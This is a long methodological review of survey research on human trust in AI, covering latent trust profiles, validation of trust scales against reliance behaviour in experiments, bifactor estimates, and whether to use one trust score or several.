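A country's average can also hide differences between its people. Latent profile analysis groups people with similar patterns of scores, whereas factor analysis groups items. The researcher chooses a number of profiles, and software estimates how common each profile is, its average score on every dimension, and each person's probability of belonging to it. The researcher repeats this with different numbers of profiles, then picks which number to use.

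Sun and colleagues applied the method to the four HAITS dimensions in the second survey and chose six profiles:

| Profile | Share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Spectrum Low-Risk Trusters | 53.7% | High on all three kinds of trust, low on perceived risk |
| Moderate Trusters | 24.7% | Moderate on everything |
| Uncertain Distrusters | 7.4% | Moderate competence trust, low affective trust, low benevolence and integrity |
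| Rational Trusters | 6.0% | High competence trust, high benevolence and integrity, low affective trust, low risk |
| Full-Spectrum Distrusters | 4.6% | Low on all three kinds of trust, high on risk |
| Full-Spectrum High-Risk Trusters | 3.7% | High on all three kinds of trust and on risk |

A single score can miss a pattern like that of the Rational Trusters, who think AI is competent without feeling close to it. But 83% of respondents belong to the three profiles that are favourable, moderate or unfavourable throughout.

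Sun and colleagues treat the High-Risk Trusters profile as evidence that trust and distrust are separate and can coexist. The profile contains only about 53 people, and a habit of agreeing with survey items would produce the same pattern.

Other results for this profile leave the question open. Its members rated their own AI literacy higher than Moderate Trusters did but scored lower on technology readiness. The readiness questionnaire includes statements about discomfort and insecurity, and agreeing with these presumably lowers the total score. A habit of agreeing would therefore tend to raise literacy scores and lower readiness scores. Alternatively, people who know AI well may be more aware of its dangers.

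With the Moderate Trusters as the reference group, people who used AI for emotional support more often were more likely to be High-Risk or Low-Risk Trusters and less likely to be in the other three profiles. This result is partly circular, because the affective trust items cover whether respondents like chatting with AI to relax and think it provides good emotional support.

### Why six profiles

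Researchers often choose the number of profiles with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. Lower is better. Sun and colleagues also considered entropy, which is closer to 1 when people fall more clearly into one profile or another, and the Lo-Mendell-Rubin test, which asks whether a model fits significantly better than one with a profile fewer. These are the results for the second survey:

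| Profiles | BIC | Entropy | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33,210 | 0.829 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 32,854 | 0.839 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 32,636 | 0.868 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 32,484 | 0.876 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 32,364 | 0.832 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 32,291 | 0.839 | 0.227 |

The six-profile model has the highest entropy, and the significance test narrowly fails to support a seventh profile. But BIC keeps falling up to eight profiles, the largest number in the table. Adding the seventh profile reduces misfit by 157 points, while the BIC penalty for its five extra parameters is only 36. A bootstrap version of the significance test also supports adding a profile at every step.

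In the first survey, entropy was highest for four profiles (0.858, against 0.836 for six), and BIC again kept falling up to seven profiles, the largest number shown. Sun and colleagues did find similar patterns when they fitted six profiles to both surveys. This is good evidence that the patterns are not due to chance in one sample, but it does not show that people fall into six distinct groups.

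BIC can keep falling as profiles are added because people differ by degree. The number of parameters in the table implies that the model treated the four scores as unrelated within each profile. Competence trust correlates at 0.66 with benevolence and integrity, so the model needs low, middle and high profiles just to reproduce that correlation. Extra profiles then approximate a smooth range of attitudes more closely. To show that the profiles are distinct types, a researcher would have to compare them with a model in which people vary continuously on the four dimensions.

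### Which country has more of each profile

Sun and colleagues then estimated how nationality and other characteristics predicted a person's profile, using odds ratios with Moderate Trusters as the baseline. If one country had 20 Rational Trusters for every 100 Moderate Trusters and the other had 4 for every 100, the odds ratio would be 20 ÷ 4 = 5. Reversing the countries would give 0.2, so readers need to know which country comes first.

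The article's list of variables codes China as 1 and the United States as 0, so a ratio above 1 should mean that Chinese participants were more likely to be in the profile. For all four profiles below, however, the text says that Americans were less likely to be members, although one ratio is below 1 and three are above it:

| Profile | Odds ratio | More likely members if China is 1 | More likely members if the US is 1 |
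|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain Distrusters | 5.11 | Chinese | Americans |
| Rational Trusters | 6.88 | Chinese | Americans |
| Full-Spectrum High-Risk Trusters | 3.78 | Chinese | Americans |
| Full-Spectrum Low-Risk Trusters | 0.49 | Americans | Chinese |

With either coding, at least one of the four sentences is wrong. According to the article's discussion, Chinese participants were concentrated among the Low-Risk Trusters, and Americans were more common in nearly all the other profiles. This agrees with the last column and suggests that the list of variables has the coding backwards. But the discussion may refer to unadjusted shares, while the odds ratios are adjusted for use, literacy and other characteristics, and the two can point in opposite directions. The number of participants from each country in each profile would show which country had more people in each.

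The unequal intercepts are also a problem here. The article's description suggests that the profiles were based on plain averages of the items. If so, an item that Chinese participants endorse more readily than equally trusting participants elsewhere could move some of them into a more trusting profile. Correcting the odds ratios would not fix this.

### Translation and sampling

The HAITS team used forward and backward translation, in which one translator translates an item into the new language and another translates it back for comparison with the original. This catches wrong words but can miss some differences in strength or connotation. For example, "AI is my close friend" could pass this check even if agreeing with it is a bolder statement in one country than in the other.

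*Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study based on a Chinese national survey, used two items meant to measure belief in the competence of automated technology, one worded positively and the other about being wary. Answers to the two items barely correlated. The cause could be the translation, the reversed wording or a local difference in what wariness implies, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a more informative method called web probing, in which researchers ask online survey respondents to explain their answers. Bilingual people could also answer the questionnaire in both languages, which would help separate the effect of language from that of country.

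Even a perfectly invariant scale cannot correct for unrepresentative samples. Sun and colleagues recruited people who had signed up to take surveys on two online panels, Credamo in China and Prolific in the United States. In the second survey, the Chinese participants were 32 years old on average and 68% were women, while the Americans were 42 on average and 52% were women. Researchers can adjust statistically for age and gender, but not for every way panel members differ from other people.

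Answers to a question about the importance of generative AI in daily life show how much the choice of participants might matter. Chinese participants averaged 5.58 in the first survey and 5.77 in the second, while Americans averaged 2.94 and then 4.87. The gap between the countries shrank from 2.64 points to 0.90, although both surveys took place between November 2024 and April 2025. Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds that much in a few months, so the two American samples, or the way they answered the question, probably differed considerably. The article's finding that half of people are Full-Spectrum Low-Risk Trusters is therefore true of the second survey's participants but may not be true of either country.

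## Checking trust scores against behaviour

People who score high on a trust questionnaire should treat an AI's answers differently from people who score low. If they don't, the questionnaire may only measure how people like to describe themselves. Researchers can test this by having people answer questions with an AI's help and recording what they do with its advice.

### What a valid score should predict

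A valid score for epistemic trust should above all predict whether a person believes an AI's answer. The most direct test is to ask her how likely a claim is to be true before and after the AI comments on it. A more trusting person should move further towards the AI's view. She should also be more likely to change her answer to match the AI's, as people with high TAIGHA scores were, and less likely to look for confirmation elsewhere.

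Changing an answer or skipping a check is a less direct sign of trust than belief is, because people can do either for other reasons. Ordinary chat logs provide even less evidence of trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they record what users say next but omit most of their beliefs and later decisions. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from experiments.

### Measures of reliance

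When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a woman guesses that a city has 200,000 inhabitants, a chatbot tells her 300,000, and she settles on 250,000. She moved 50,000 of the 100,000 between her guess and the chatbot's figure, so the weight she gave its advice is 50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

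The weight of advice shows how far people follow an AI, but not whether they were right to. For that, researchers need to know which of its answers were correct:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers given

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers given.

Accepting an answer isn't always a sign of influence, because a person might have chosen the same one without help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This makes two stricter measures possible:

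relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

All four measures require questions with a correct answer, which many uses of generative AI don't have. For open-ended work, researchers can instead measure how similar a person's text is to the AI's advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans, and a quarter of those written after AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of those written without advice.

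### Two users who accept 76 answers

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Anna accepts 72 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 76 answers at random, so he can expect about 61 right ones and 15 wrong ones.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 76 | 76 |
| Over-reliance | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| Under-reliance | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 19 ÷ 80 = 24% |
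| Accepted answers that are right | 72 ÷ 76 = 95% | 61 ÷ 76 = 80% |

Both accept 76% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, so both seem well calibrated overall, but only Anna can tell right answers from wrong ones.

A questionnaire about the AI in general could give Anna and Ben the same trust score, which would be a valid measure of their trust because they accept the same number of answers. But it would not show that Ben is far more likely to be misled. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Their review compares methods and does not combine the studies' results into an average correlation between trust and reliance.

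### Trust and fact-checking

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. Afterwards, participants rated four statements about trusting chatbots for information, adapted from the Jian scale and its three-item version.

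The researchers estimated how each behaviour changed when trust was one standard deviation higher. The table gives the factor by which the odds changed:

| Behaviour | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | × 1.7 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | × 2.0 |
| Choosing the correct answer, over all questions | × 1.06 (not significant) |
| Sending the chatbot a message | × 2.7 |
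| Opening another AI source | × 0.31 |
| Opening any other website | × 0.07 |

People with higher trust scores agreed with the chatbot more and checked it less, as expected if the scale is valid. The last figure makes the difference look bigger than it is, because it describes the odds for a given individual and individuals differed enormously in this experiment. For example, 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened them for none.

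Trust made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because it raised accuracy when the chatbot was right and lowered it when the chatbot was wrong. That result depends on the chatbot being wrong half the time. With a chatbot that was right 19 times out of 20, the same readiness to agree would probably have raised people's scores. The experiment also doesn't show that trust is more closely tied to over-reliance than to accepting right answers, since the gap between 1.7 and 2.0 is well within the margin of error.

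Checking an AI's answers is a reasonable sign of low trust, but it says little about whether a person judges those answers well. Visiting ordinary websites had no detectable relation to accuracy, while visiting other AI sources was associated with slightly higher accuracy. The researchers deliberately chose questions for which search results were misleading, so these findings may not hold for easier questions.

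Participants also rated how difficult each question was for the chatbot. These ratings predicted agreement much better than general trust did. When the chatbot was wrong, a difficulty rating one standard deviation higher went with about 85% lower odds of agreeing. Some of that may be hindsight, since people gave the rating after choosing their answer, and someone who has just rejected the chatbot's suggestion has a reason to call the question hard. But people probably judge individual answers as well as the system as a whole, and a general trust score doesn't capture those judgements.

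### Whether separate dimensions predict different behaviour

The same three researchers also ran an experiment with two trust scores, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood-barrier project. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again. Of the 291 who had approved the budget at first, 166 (57%) now rejected it. Only 11 of the other 116 moved towards the experts.

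Participants then completed two three-item scales. The "emotional trust" items asked whether they felt secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant for their decision. The "competent trust" items asked whether it was honest, had integrity and gave unbiased information, so despite the name they were mostly about character. These are the standardised coefficients for each score with the other held constant:

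| | Competent trust | Emotional trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the budget after the chat | 0.209 | 0.114 (not significant) |
| Losing confidence in the experts | 0.196 | −0.200 |

It is tempting to conclude that only competent trust affects decisions. But the two scores correlate at about 0.775, so most people who scored high on one scored high on the other. We can estimate how each score would relate to the decision by itself by adding the part it shares with the other. Ignoring the remaining variables in the model, this gives

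competent trust: 0.209 + 0.775 × 0.114 = 0.30

emotional trust: 0.114 + 0.775 × 0.209 = 0.28.

Either score alone would have predicted the decision about equally well. For lost confidence, the same calculation gives 0.04 for competent trust and −0.05 for emotional trust, so neither score alone would have predicted it. But people whose competent trust was high relative to their emotional trust lost more confidence in the experts. This is some evidence that the two dimensions predict different things, though it depends on the minority of people whose scores differed much, and it needs replication. The scenario also had no right answer, so the experiment measured reliance but could not show whether anyone relied too much.

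### Trust measured after the decision

In both experiments, people rated their trust after deciding whether to follow the AI. Participants who have just taken its advice may report more trust because they want to seem consistent, or because the conversation impressed them. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* randomly assigned people to receive AI advice or work alone. Those who received advice gained more confidence in generative AI during the task than those who worked alone, so using an AI can raise trust in it.

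It is better to measure trust before the behaviour it is supposed to predict. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) planned to do this by asking people about their trust at the end of each problem, then recording whether they accepted the AI's answer to the next one. The paper also cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. A rating of one system during one task has a better chance of predicting that reliance because it is closer to the behaviour.

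*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports another experiment, in which trust scores correlated at 0.43 with following the AI's recommendations, which would mean that trust accounted for 18% of the variation. But the correlations within the three conditions the paper lists were all negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. The overall correlation could still be positive if people in some conditions both trusted the AI more and agreed with it much more often, or if the two analyses scored agreement differently. Without an explanation for this discrepancy, the 0.43 correlation is weak evidence that people who trust the AI more follow more of its advice.

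### Trust ratings and the AI's track record

If people are well calibrated, their trust should also depend on how often the AI has been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to defend.

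In the third experiment, the AI was right in the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. Half the conditions included feedback, meaning that participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. These are the shares who gave up their right answer in the fifth conversation:

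| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the AI that had been right. Without feedback, they relied on it slightly less than on the other AI, but the difference was not significant. The 67% also shows that good calibration over several answers can lead to a mistake on the next one, because these people had good reason to trust an adviser that then misled them.

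Participants rated the AI adviser at the end. With feedback, they considered it more reliable if it had been right, which matched their behaviour. Without feedback, neither their reliability ratings nor their reliance depended on its record, but their ratings of how deceptive it was did. People may have noticed something wrong with the arguments without becoming any harder to persuade. If so, a questionnaire with many items about deception could detect a change that doesn't affect reliance.

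The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right every time before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% respectively, which was not a significant difference. A good record also raised ratings of reliability for GPT-5 but not for humans.

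This is encouraging evidence for trust ratings, but only at the group level. When an AI performs well, average ratings and average reliance can both rise even if, among people who saw the same performance, those who gave higher ratings are no more likely to rely on it. To validate a questionnaire for comparing individuals, researchers would need to correlate ratings with reliance within each condition.

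### Why other questionnaires are weaker evidence

Many researchers validate trust scales by correlating them with other self-reports, because a second questionnaire is much cheaper than an experiment. Such correlations can show that a new scale resembles an old one, but not that either predicts what people do. Some of the correlation may also come from how people fill in questionnaires. If the habit of agreeing were as strong as in the earlier example (a variance of 0.5, against 1 for each attitude), scores for two unrelated attitudes, both measured with favourable items, would correlate at 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33.

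Self-reports can also invite conclusions about behaviour that nobody observed. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. The students rated their overall trust in ChatGPT and their trust in it for 11 tasks. Here are six of them:

| Task | Average trust (1 to 5) | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
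| Explaining | 3.02 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Sourcing references | 2.19 | 0.31 |

Bouyzourn and Birch highlight the last row. ChatGPT was known for inventing references, yet confidence in its referencing correlated most strongly with overall trust. They take this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically.

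The data don't support that conclusion well. Referencing had the strongest correlation with overall trust of the 11 tasks, but students' ratings of ChatGPT's expertise had a stronger one, at 0.55. With 115 people, a correlation of 0.31 can't be reliably distinguished from 0.24. More importantly, students trusted ChatGPT less for references than for any other task, so on average they seem to have known about the problem. One postgraduate told an interviewer that he had become more careful after looking up references that didn't exist. To find automation bias, the study would have had to record whether students accepted false references.

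The other rows may matter more for anyone building a trust scale. Overall trust correlated significantly with trust in only three of the 11 tasks, and hardly at all with trust in summaries, the task for which students trusted ChatGPT most. Since a general rating is only weakly related to how far students trust ChatGPT's summaries, it is unlikely to predict whether they will check one.

Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI*, analysed a larger set of self-reports from 514 Danish adults surveyed in 2024. They built a network of 29 variables covering trust, knowledge of AI, experience with AI tools, exposure to science news and personal background. As in exploratory graph analysis, each link represents the association between two variables with the others held constant.

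People who considered generative AI reliable were more likely to think it uses only trustworthy sources and that its output is always true. The other trust items were connected to these beliefs only through reliability. Whether people felt that the AI welcomed their engagement was instead linked to whether they knew how it works, for example that it takes the earlier conversation into account. Trust in a chatbot's warmth and responsiveness therefore correlates with different beliefs than trust in its reliability.

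The link between reliability and truth is relevant to epistemic trust, but it is partly built into the questions. In the survey's knowledge test, "always true" is a wrong answer, but agreeing with it is also an extreme form of epistemic trust, so the two items may measure much the same attitude. Agergaard and colleagues describe trust as mediating between knowledge and beliefs, but a single survey cannot show which came first.

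In the Danish survey, none of the questions about experience with AI tools was linked to trust. In Edinburgh, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than other students did (3.43 against 2.85 out of 5). The Danish questions covered whether people had heard of or used each tool, and about half had never used ChatGPT, whereas the Edinburgh survey compared frequent with infrequent use. The method for building the network also leaves out weak links, so two variables without a link may still be related. Neither survey recorded whether anyone believed or checked an actual answer from an AI tool.

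### When attitude and behaviour diverge

A trust score can fail to predict behaviour even if it measures trust well. Suppose that checking an answer costs £1 worth of time and always reveals a mistake. A trusting user thinks that 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, and a wary user thinks that 30% are. Each checks only if the expected loss from a mistake is more than £1:

| Cost of a mistake | Trusting user's expected loss | Wary user's expected loss | Who checks |
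|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £0.10 | £0.60 | Neither |
| £10 | £0.50 | £3 | Only the wary user |
| £1,000 | £50 | £300 | Both |

A researcher who studied only trivial questions or only very serious ones would find no relation between trust and checking. The two users' opinions of the AI differ as much in those cases as in the middle row, but the stakes determine whether they check. Making answers harder to check has a similar effect to lowering the stakes, because even wary people stop checking when it takes too long. Raees and Papangelis describe both influences in their review, and note that people tend to rely more on AI when they lack expertise and the task gets harder.

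A decision is a poor test of trust in an adviser if the advice has little effect on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated language models as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but the type of adviser made no difference to their donations. People who received no advice donated about as much, so the donations are only weak evidence against the ratings.

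Other traits can also make attitude and behaviour diverge. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI scored lower on competent trust in the assistant but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: these people may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or they may have used it without thinking highly of its source.

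Random error also weakens the relation, especially when researchers observe only one decision per person. Suppose that trust and reliance truly correlate at 0.6, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, and a single decision has a reliability of only 0.3 as a measure of someone's usual behaviour. The expected correlation is then

0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.31.

A correlation of about 0.3 with one decision is therefore compatible with a good scale and a fairly strong link between trust and behaviour. If the researcher recorded enough decisions to raise the reliability of the behaviour measure to 0.8, the expected correlation would be 0.51.

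Researchers shouldn't use these explanations to excuse a scale that never predicts anything. A fair test would measure people's trust in a particular system for a particular task, then have them judge many right and wrong answers, with moderate stakes and a practical way to check the answers. Participants would say how likely they think each answer is to be true before saying what they would do with it. If people with high trust scores were no more inclined to believe the answers, it would be hard to argue that the scale measures epistemic trust.

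## Choosing between one trust score and several

A researcher using the 22-item Human-AI Trust Scale (HAITS) can average all the items into one trust score or keep four separate scores for affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The choice matters most in studies where trust is one variable among many, because readers then see a single coefficient for "trust" and may not learn what went into it.

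### The case for one score

A single trust score requires fewer items than several scores. Each dimension needs at least three or four items, and a survey about teaching or wellbeing may have room for only ten about AI. A total score also contains less random error than a score based on a few of its items.

Using several scores also means running more tests. A researcher who correlates four trust scores with ten outcomes gets 40 correlations. If trust were unrelated to all ten outcomes, about two of the 40 would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

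The dimensions also overlap. When perceived risk is reversed so that a high score means low risk, the correlations between the four HAITS factors range from 0.27 to 0.66 and average 0.53. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) presents a 27-item scale on which people place an AI between pairs of opposite words. Its cognitive and affective factors correlate at 0.78. Estimating the separate effects of two scores that correlate this strongly takes about two and a half times as many people as it would if the scores were uncorrelated.

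Sun and colleagues used a total HAITS score in their validity tests in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. The total correlated at 0.59 with how important people considered generative AI in their lives and at 0.44 with how often they used it. These correlations are a reasonable quick check that the scale measures something relevant, but both were stronger for affective trust than for competence trust. The total also correlated at 0.12 with trust in strangers, which was related to affective and competence trust but not to perceived risk.

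### How much of a total reflects one thing

A total is easiest to defend if most of its variation comes from something that all the items share. Researchers can test this with a bifactor model, in which every item reflects a general factor and also a group factor that it shares only with similar items:

answer = general loading × general trust + group loading × group factor + error.

The general and group factors are uncorrelated, so the variance of a total divides neatly between them. Hierarchical omega is the general factor's share:

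hierarchical omega = (sum of general loadings)² ÷ variance of the total.

Take the ten invented items from the section on reliability, five about believing a chatbot and five about feeling close to it, which correlated at 0.6 within each set and 0.2 between sets. The general factor has to account for the 0.2 that all items share, so each general loading is √0.2 = 0.447. The total had a variance of 44, which gives

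hierarchical omega = (10 × 0.447)² ÷ 44 = 20 ÷ 44 = 0.45.

The total score had a reliability of 0.91, but less than half of its variation reflects a general attitude. Because there are only two sets of items, calculating that share requires assuming that both reflect the general attitude equally strongly.

HAITS has four sets, and its published loadings and correlations allow a rough estimate without that assumption. Suppose general trust is the reason why the four factors correlate. The loadings on general trust that best reproduce the six correlations are about 0.89 for competence trust, 0.81 for benevolence and integrity, 0.67 for affective trust and 0.57 for low perceived risk. Combining these with the item loadings gives the following shares of the variation in each score, rounded to the nearest percent:

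| Score | General trust | Specific to the dimension | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| Benevolence and integrity | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Affective trust | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| Perceived risk | 29% | 60% | 11% |
| Total of all 22 items | 78% | 17% | 5% |

The middle column of the last row adds up what is specific to each of the four dimensions. Hierarchical omega is therefore about 0.78, which makes the HAITS total a much better summary than the total in the invented example. The competence score adds little to the total. Most of the information in the affective trust and perceived risk scores is specific to them, so a researcher who wants to report only two separate scores alongside the total should probably choose those.

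The estimate is rough because one general factor does not reproduce the correlations exactly. It predicts a correlation of 0.38 between affective trust and low perceived risk, for instance, but the observed figure is 0.27. A bifactor model fitted to the original answers would give a better estimate, but a good fit would not prove that general trust exists. The bifactor model will usually fit at least as well as the ordinary four-factor model because it has 44 loadings to adjust for the 22 items, while the four-factor model has only 28 numbers to adjust. The general factor might also be a liking for AI, or partly a habit of agreeing with statements, since 17 of the 22 items are favourable to AI.

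### When two scores can be compared

A researcher may also want to know whether a particular person trusts an AI's competence more than she feels close to it. This requires a reliable difference between her two scores. If both scores vary equally,

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation).

The correlation here is between the scores, which is a little lower than the correlation between the factors because of random error. These are the results for four pairs:

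| Pair of scores | Correlation between factors | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive and affective trust, 27-item scale | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Competence and affective trust, HAITS | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Competence trust and benevolence and integrity, HAITS | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Closeness and reliance, Trust-In-LLMs Index | 0.94 | 0.24 |

About three quarters of the variation in the difference between closeness and reliance is random error. Someone who scores higher on one than on the other probably does so by chance, so a single score would lose little information. The difference between the two scores on the 27-item scale contains much less error, despite the high correlation between its factors, because both scores are extremely reliable (0.98 and 0.96). Some of that reliability may come from near-synonyms among the scale's words, but a high correlation alone is still not a sufficient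 reason to merge two scores.

### One score for eight qualities

The PT-LLM-8 is a short scale designed to give one score. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues present it in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. They started from TrustLLM, other researchers' framework for testing language models on more than 30 benchmark datasets, and wrote one item for each of the eight qualities it covers. They replaced "machine ethics" with compliance with the law because they thought ordinary users could not judge a model's ethics reliably.

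Every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", where the primary LLM is the language model the respondent uses most. Answers run from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The table gives the average answers of 752 people in the UK, and the share of the variation in each item that a single factor explained in half of the sample:

| Quality | What the respondent trusts the model to do | Average | Explained by the factor |
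|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Give accurate and reliable information | 7.07 | 56% |
| Privacy | Keep personal data secure and confidential | 5.93 | 44% |
| Fairness | Answer without bias | 6.78 | 53% |
| Safety | Avoid harmful content | 7.50 | 42% |
| Robustness | Perform well on different topics | 7.95 | 57% |
| Transparency | Explain how it produces its answers | 7.30 | 47% |
| Accountability | Use feedback to correct errors and biases | 7.22 | 42% |
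| Laws and regulations | Give answers that comply with the law | 7.65 | 55% |

The evidence for one dominant factor is fairly strong. In the exploratory half of the sample, the first eigenvalue was 5.15 and the next only 0.67, and parallel analysis also indicated one factor. Reliability was 0.90, and the scale passed all four steps of the invariance test for men and women. However, the researchers included only people who used their model almost daily or relied on it significantly, so less committed users might answer differently.

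The confirmatory test was less clear. CFI was 0.96 and SRMR 0.03, but RMSEA was 0.09. A single-factor model of eight items estimates eight loadings from 28 correlations, which should leave 20 degrees of freedom. The reported model has 17, so it also includes links between three pairs of items.

Yankouskaya and colleagues attribute their model's high RMSEA (0.09) to chance and the small number of degrees of freedom. They simulated 2,000 samples in which the model was exactly right and got a median RMSEA of 0.06, with 95% of the values between about 0.05 and 0.08. But 0.09 is above that range, so the simulation suggests some misfit. The simulated values are also puzzling, because with a correct model, chi-square should fall below its degrees of freedom in about half of the samples, which would make their RMSEA zero.

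A total can still serve as a summary. The researchers recommend using it as the main score and also looking at individual items, with caution, to see which qualities are behind it. They point out that a total can stay the same while perceived accuracy improves and perceived privacy gets worse. For example, if a company released a more accurate model in the same month as a data leak, the truthfulness rating might rise by two points and the privacy rating fall by two, leaving the average unchanged.

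Single items work better for groups than for individuals. With 752 people, the average for privacy is accurate to within about 0.2 points, so users clearly had less confidence in their model's privacy than in its range of topics. One person's low answer on privacy is harder to interpret because the general factor leaves 56% of the variation in that item unexplained, and a single item cannot show how much of that reflects a real opinion about privacy rather than random error.

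The total was also higher among people who said their model helped them more in their personal lives (standardised coefficient 0.31). A helpful model may seem more accurate, more private, or better in every respect, and analysing each item separately would show which. The truthfulness item is the most relevant to research on epistemic trust. It correlates at 0.75 with the sum of the other seven items, but most of the total concerns other qualities.

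### How averaging can erase a difference

Suppose three people rate their competence trust and their caution from 1 to 7. A researcher assumes that caution is a lack of trust and reverses it by subtracting each answer from 8:

| | Competence trust | Caution | Caution reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Deepak | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Emma | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Carla thinks the AI is very good but checks it carefully. Emma thinks it is poor but doesn't check it. They have the same trust score as Deepak, who thinks it is fairly good and checks it with moderate care.

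Averaging can also hide a strong relation with an outcome. Suppose exam marks rise by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of competence trust, because trusting students get more help from the AI. Marks also rise by 0.4 with caution, because cautious students catch more of its mistakes. If competence trust and caution are uncorrelated, together they explain

0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32,

or 32% of the variation in marks. The combined score adds competence trust and subtracts caution, so its correlation with marks is

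(0.4 − 0.4) ÷ √2 = 0.

Dividing by √2 adjusts for the larger spread of a sum of two scores. A researcher who used only this combined score would conclude that trust is unrelated to exam results.

That is an extreme case, and the damage depends on how each dimension relates to the outcome:

| Effect of competence trust | Effect of caution | Explained by two scores | Explained by one score |
|---|---|---|---|
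| 0.4 | −0.4 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 16% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 32% | 0% |

In the top row, caution lowers the outcome as much as competence trust raises it, so a single score combining the two predicts the outcome as well as separate scores would. This pattern could hold for how often people accept an answer without checking it. The same combined score can still be useless for predicting exam marks, even in the same group of students.

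In practice, dimensions of trust usually correlate, so high scores on some are less likely to completely cancel out low scores on others. In the HAITS survey, about 17% of people had mixed profiles rather than high, middling or low trust throughout. A total score would describe most of the others reasonably well.

### Trust and the effort of checking

Several published studies have measured more than one dimension of trust and then analysed a single trust variable. Liu and Liu asked 439 researchers in China about the quality of the AI tools they used, their confidence in their own research abilities, their wellbeing, and the mental effort of checking AI output. They measured trust with ETGAI-HE, the scale for higher education, but cut its six dimensions to two, with nine items in all. A two-factor model fitted acceptably (CFI = 0.96, RMSEA = 0.08). Liu and Liu reported that the two factors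 passed the Fornell-Larcker test, and then combined them into one score.

This score served as a moderator, a variable that changes how strongly two others are related. People who considered their AI tools better reported less effort in checking, and this relation was stronger among those with more trust:

change in effort per point of quality = −0.36 − 0.21 × (trust − 3.22).

The average trust score was 3.22. For someone one standard deviation below that average, an extra point of quality went with 0.15 points less effort, which was not statistically significant. For someone one standard deviation above it, an extra point of quality went with 0.56 points less effort.

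Liu and Liu can still claim that the relation between quality and effort was stronger among people who scored higher on these nine items, but they cannot tell which of the two dimensions was responsible. If both dimensions vary equally, the −0.21 could come from −0.21 for one and zero for the other, or from −0.105 for each. A reanalysis with the two dimensions as separate moderators could distinguish these possibilities, and Liu and Liu offer to share their raw data.

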